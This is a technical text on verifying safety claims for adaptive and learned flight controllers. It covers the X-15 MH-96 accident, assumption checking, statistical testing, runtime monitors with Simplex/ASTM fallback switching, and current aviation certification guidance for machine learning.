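The best-known accident involving an adaptive flight controller happened long before L1 control. The aircraft was the third X-15, a rocket-powered research plane. Its adaptive system, the MH-96, adjusted the gains that set how strongly the control surfaces responded to the aircraft's motion. It raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then held the gain near that level. This let the system cope with large changes in air density without a detailed model, and it had worked on dozens of flights before the accident.

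On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 to an altitude of about 81 km. During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the control system and distracted him. The aircraft drifted off its intended heading, and on the way down it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 36 km, upside down in a steep dive. Recovery was still possible at that height, but the MH-96 had begun a sustained oscillation in pitch. As the aircraft fell into denser air, its control surfaces became more powerful, and the oscillation prevented the system from reducing the gain to compensate. The pitching grew more violent, and the aircraft broke up at about 20 km, killing Adams.

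The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument display and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance as a contributing factor. Adaptation contributed to the accident after the spin, when the failure to lower the gain removed the remaining chance of recovery. It did not cause the earlier deviation from heading.

The MH-96 accident resembles the failures in the previous section, where an adaptive loop responds badly once its actuators or its own oscillation take it outside the conditions it was designed for. It did not disprove a modern tube or barrier theorem, because no one had proved a limit on the aircraft's motion under the MH-96. Dozens of successful flights had not revealed the problem because none had involved a recovery like this one.

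| Platform | Layer | Learned part | Disturbance | Result | Guarantee checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | L1 compensator | Policy | Weak motor, weights, rubber band | PILCO from 2 to 6 successes in 6, SAC from 2 to 5 | No; task success only |
| Five simulated robots | L1 compensator | Model and policy | Noise in commands or measurements | Higher reward in 14 of 15 cases | No; reward only |
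| Simulated six-motor drone | Adaptation inside the policy | Whole policy | 6 N wind, changed mass and size | Error below 10 cm in wind, against 50 cm | Violations counted only with true conditions supplied |
| 0.63 kg quadrotor | L1 compensator | None | Eleven kinds, including a broken propeller | Flew where the baseline crashed | No; tube radius not computed |
| 0.75 kg racing quadrotor | L1 compensator | None | 450 g payload, fan, swinging weight | Height error from over 35 cm to under 1 cm with payload | No; tracking error only |
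| Neural-Fly drone | Adaptive coefficients | Regressors | Wind up to 12.1 m/s | Smaller errors than rival controllers | Stability proved; tests measured tracking |
| AirSTAR model and Learjet | L1 flight controller | None | Degraded stability or handling | Successful piloted tests | No; handling and tracking |
| X-15 | MH-96 gain adaptation | None | Recovery from a high-speed spin | Oscillation, then break-up | No guarantee existed |

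## Checking a safety claim and preparing a fallback

The X-15's adaptive system failed after dozens of good flights, so a flight record alone is a poor reason to accept a safety claim. A proof shows only that the machine stays safe if its assumptions hold, so whoever judges the claim spends most of their effort checking them.

### The assumptions and their evidence

A safety claim should name a constraint and a period of time. For example, "the height stays above zero for ten minutes after the drone first reaches 50 cm" can be checked, while "the drone avoids the floor" is too vague. The first claim doesn't cover take-off or landing, so those need a separate argument. If the claim is a probability, the assessor should also ask whether it applies to each instant or to the whole flight.

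The assessor then lists every assumption in the proof, including any that its author may have thought too obvious to mention, such as exact measurements. The assessor also has to calculate whether the starting state lies inside the tightened set, whether every safe state has a command within the motors' limits that satisfies the filter's condition, and whether lag and delay are small enough.

Suppose a designer submits the adaptive filter with a tightened set, using α = 1 per second and Γ = 20:

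u ≥ θ̂ + 0.025 − x.

The estimate θ̂ stays between 0 and 1 m/s. The motors can deliver a climb rate of up to 1.5 m/s with a lag of 33 ms, and the computer adds about 15 ms of delay. The evidence in the table is invented, but the findings follow from the drone's equations.

| Item | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Height above zero for ten minutes after reaching 50 cm | Written claim | Definite; excludes take-off and landing |
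| Downdraught between 0 and 1 m/s | 300 separate flights in one building, none above 0.8 m/s | At 95% confidence, fewer than 1 flight in 100 exceeds 1 m/s in that building |
| Downdraught constant | None | Unsupported, but harmless after the first 0.05 s |
| Start inside the tightened set | Starts at 50 cm | Passes; needs 2.5 cm in theory and about 6 cm with motor lag |
| Safe command within limits | Filter asks for at most about 1.05 m/s | Passes; the limit is 1.5 m/s |
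| Height known to within 2 cm | Sensor calibration | Passes with 0.5 cm to spare |
| Lag and delay | Measured step response | Passes; about 50 ms in total, against the filter's one-second time scale |
| Motors deliver the commanded climb rate | Bench test with a full battery | Fails for a low battery |

The starting height shows why the checks have to be done together. By the theorem, the drone could start 2.5 cm above the floor. But if a 1 m/s downdraught begins while the drone is hovering at that height, the drone dips about 3 cm below the floor before its motors can compensate.

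The theorem requires the downdraught to be constant, and the designer has no evidence that it is. An assessor can still accept this item because, after the first 0.05 s, the filter is the fixed worst-case filter with a little extra margin, so it covers any downdraught in the range, constant or not.

The low battery is a real fault. If it leaves the motors delivering only 70 per cent of each command, a 1 m/s downdraught carries the drone through the floor and, according to the equations, it settles 40 cm below. The check on motor limits doesn't reveal this because the filter's commands stay within those limits but are too small to make up for the shortfall. The designer could require the drone to land before the battery gets too weak, but would then need a test to establish when that happens.

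### Trying to break the bound

After the calculations, the assessor should try to make the drone fail. Random simulation is inefficient for this. Suppose a crash requires a strong downdraught, a weak battery and a low start, each in the worst tenth of its range. If the three are independent, they coincide in one run in a thousand, so 100 random runs have about a 10 per cent chance of including one. An engineer who knows the equations would try that combination first.

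Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, tested a safety filter that limits a simulated quadrotor's roll and pitch to 60 degrees. On the path used in training, the drone never exceeded the roll limit. When they started it far from the path, it rolled to 99.9 degrees. (They report 3,069 violating episodes in a test that they describe as having 200, so one can't work out a failure rate.)

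A deliberate search finds weaknesses, but to estimate the probability of a violation, the assessor needs runs drawn at random from the intended conditions. If each run breaks the constraint with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit, which is close to 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the violation probability could still be about 3 per cent. One violation in 100 runs raises the limit to 4.7 per cent. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

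The runs also have to be independent. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) simulated a learned quadrotor controller with measurements that arrived 60 ms late. All 200 runs were safe, which would put the limit at 1.5 per cent if they were independent. But they came from running five trained policies in the same 40 scenarios. If the outcome depends mainly on the scenario, there are effectively only 40 tests, and the limit is about 7 per cent.

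Neither figure applies to conditions outside the test. When Tsai and colleagues raised the delay to 100 ms, no policy stayed safe.

Hardware tests are more informative when the engineer measures how much margin is left rather than only counting crashes. With the drone on a tether, the engineer can add delay in software, a few milliseconds at a time. If the drone starts to oscillate well before the added delay reaches the calculated margin, the model is missing something, perhaps a flexible arm or a slow sensor.

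### Alarms during operation

Some assumptions can fail after the assessor has approved them, so the machine should check them as it runs.

**Prediction error.** A predictor like the L1 compensator's can run beside any filter as a monitor. With the settings used earlier (A = −1 and Γ = 10,000), its error stays within about 1 cm for any steady downdraught up to 1 m/s. If the downdraught rises to 1.2 m/s, the estimate stops at its outer limit of 1.1 m/s and the prediction error climbs towards 10 cm. If the height sensor can be wrong by 2 cm, the alarm threshold must be raised to 3 cm, and the alarm may then take 0.7 s to sound. It could miss downdraughts between 1 and 1.15 m/s, so the filter should handle downdraughts of up to 1.15 m/s.

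An empty parameter set means that no parameter value fits the measurements, so the model, the noise allowance or the assumed rate of drift is wrong. A non-empty set is much weaker evidence that all three are right, as the drifting downdraught example showed.

When no command satisfies the filter's condition, Cesareo and colleagues send the policy's uncorrected command, limited to what the motors can do. This is a bad choice for a safety layer, because it gives the policy control when the filter is needed most. They report that the filter found a solution at every step, even in the tests where the drone rolled past its limit. The likely explanation is that their optimisation problem has no torque limits, so a solution could call for more torque than the motors had. An infeasibility alarm would have missed these violations, which only a monitor on the roll angle would have caught.

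**Lasting saturation.** Motors often reach their limits briefly in a fast manoeuvre, but if they stay there, the filter has no control authority left. An alarm on the estimate would be useless for the drone in the table, because its estimate reaches the upper limit in every flight.

### Switching to a simpler controller

When an alarm goes off, another controller must be ready to take over. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the usual arrangement to the 1998 Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a high-performance one that nobody can fully verify. Aviation engineers call the general method runtime assurance, and its industry standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

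In that standard, the unverified part is the "complex function". A safety monitor tracks either this function or the aircraft, and a switch passes control to a recovery function when the monitor detects that a threshold has been crossed. The threshold lies inside the outer bounds that define safety, and the recovery function has to work in the space between the two. If the aircraft leaves the outer bounds, the whole system has failed. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s is a working example. Its complex function is the pilot, and an autopilot takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

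The switch happens in time only if the threshold allows for everything that occurs from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including detection and switching. ASTM requires the designer to quantify all of this.

In the worst case for the drone, the filter has failed and the policy is commanding full descent. The drone is falling at 2.5 m/s, with 1.5 m/s due to its motors and 1 m/s due to downward-moving air. The fallback commands full climb.

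| Stage | Height used |
|---|---|
| Detection and switching, 0.1 s | 25 cm |
| Motors reverse, with 33 ms lag | 5 cm |
| Error in the height sensor | 2 cm |
| Total, rounded up | 33 cm |

So the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 33 cm or higher, which makes the lowest part of the room unusable. In a downdraught stronger than about 0.7 m/s, the adaptive filter would normally let the drone settle below 33 cm, so the fallback would take over even though nothing was wrong. ASTM tells designers to choose a threshold with an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

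Unlike the alarms, the height trigger works whatever the cause of the trouble, but it still depends on a bound on the downdraught speed. In a 1.2 m/s downdraught, the same recovery needs 36 cm and the drone hits the floor. Designing for 1.4 m/s would raise the threshold to only 40 cm, which seems worthwhile. Above 1.5 m/s, the motors can't hold the drone up.

A fallback can also share a weakness with the layer it replaces. With the battery at 70 per cent, full climb delivers 1.05 m/s, so the fallback can barely save the drone in a 1 m/s downdraught where the filter could not. At 65 per cent, no controller could save the drone in that downdraught. This is why ASTM limits use of the system to its coverage, the operating conditions where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it.

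The designer also has to decide which side of the switch the adaptive layer belongs on. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft with a neural network that learns the difference between the model and the real dynamics. They treat that adaptive controller as the complex function and a human safety pilot as the recovery function. Similarly, for a learned policy with a compensator, it is usually sensible to leave both on the unverified side and use a fixed controller as the fallback. While the fixed controller is in control, the compensator's predictor should receive its commands, just as it should receive a filter's overrides.

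### When an assumption fails

When a design fails a check, the designer can often add margin instead of rejecting it. To cover motors at 70 per cent strength, the drone's filter would have to be designed for a downdraught of up to 1.43 m/s. It would then command almost all of the 1.5 m/s available, and would keep the drone about 1.5 m above the floor in still air.

Limiting the policy's commanded speed helps when the problem is lag or reaction time. For example, limiting commanded descent to 0.5 m/s lowers the fallback's threshold from 33 to 20 cm. Slower commands don't help with the weak battery, because the drone has to resist the downdraught even when the policy commands no movement.

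A more drastic option lets the policy choose only among actions that an engineer has certified in advance. For the drone, the policy could pick a gain k of 4, 5 or 6 per second in the rule u = k(r − x), with the target r fixed at 50 cm. A downdraught of at most 1 m/s then pushes the drone no more than 25 cm below the target, whichever gain the policy picks and however often it switches. This limit holds even if the policy is badly trained or random.

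Machines with more states need a stronger condition, because two controllers that are each stable can become unstable when a policy alternates between them. Tsai and colleagues require one matrix P that works for every controller in the list:

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every i.

Here Aᵢ describes the tracking error z under controller i, and Q is positive definite. The quantity V = zᵀPz then decreases under every controller whenever it is large compared with the effect of the changing reference path. If the set where V ≤ ρ is large enough to absorb that effect and small enough to fit inside the permitted errors, no sequence of controller choices can take the state out of the set. The earlier paper *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed et al., 2026) gave each controller its own P, which does not rule out instability from switching. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain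 Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (Zahed, Tsai et al., 2026) also limited how quickly the policy could switch, which is unnecessary with a common P.

Their policy chooses one of 81 sets of gains every tenth of a second. To test the certificate, they started the simulated quadrotor from 100 states, some of them near the edge of the certified set. From each state, they flew it with a fixed controller, each of five learned policies, and random switching. All 700 runs stayed inside the certified set.

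Restricting the policy to a list of controllers makes it less flexible, because it can tune a controller but can't discover a new manoeuvre. On the main test, the learned policy had an average hovering error of 10.9 mm, compared with 13.3 mm for one fixed controller from the same list. That 2.4 mm improvement is modest given that it required training a neural network, though the task was easy.

The certificate also assumes an exact model, no delay and no motor saturation, so it doesn't replace an adaptive layer. "Safe" here means only that the tracking errors stay within their limits. With the 60 ms delay, a comparison policy was safe in just 2 per cent of runs. Its list had a wider range of gains, for which the researchers' program found no common P. The certificate doesn't cover delay, so the whole difference may instead come from the comparison list's more aggressive gains, which usually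 tolerate less delay.

### What aviation guidance accepts

ASTM's 2021 standard, which it lists as active, offers the clearest route for a learned policy. The designer has to show the coverage and timing of the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and develop them to the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets, but doesn't have to verify the policy itself. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that this is the level the policy's job would have required. If an error in that job could be catastrophic, the monitor and fallback need level A, the strictest in aviation.

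A safety filter does not fit ASTM's scheme well, because the switch must always have exactly one source, either the complex function or a recovery function. A filter instead makes small corrections to the policy's command. A designer could present the filter as a recovery function, but every assumption in the filter's theorem would then become a requirement that needs evidence at the full level of assurance.

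The standard is also meant to let designers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Adaptive layers make this harder because a new policy can invalidate a measured error bound. Any monitor or fallback that relies on that bound would then need checking again.

Guidance on certifying the learned part is less advanced. The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. The draft of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to models trained offline by supervised learning and then frozen, and to level C at most, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A policy that imitates recorded commands might qualify, but one trained by reinforcement learning or retrained in flight would not. A hand-written compensator contains no trained model, so the exclusion of adaptive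 machine learning may not apply to it. The standard is late, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with publication due at the end of December 2026 and a study of what reinforcement learning would need due in June 2027.

The European aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning in June and took comments until August. It has also proposed specifications for trustworthy AI under the EU's AI Act, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a further proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. In September, EASA suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, including where the limits of the operating conditions lie, whether the tests cover abnormal and edge cases, how the evidence connects to the safety assessment, and how the operator will notice if performance degrades.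 An applicant with a completed assumption table and working alarms could answer most of them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published a roadmap for AI safety. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* that one of the roadmap's principles is to work within existing certification processes. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which presents research for the FAA, builds a safety argument from explicit premises for a machine-learning system at design assurance level A, though it carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.
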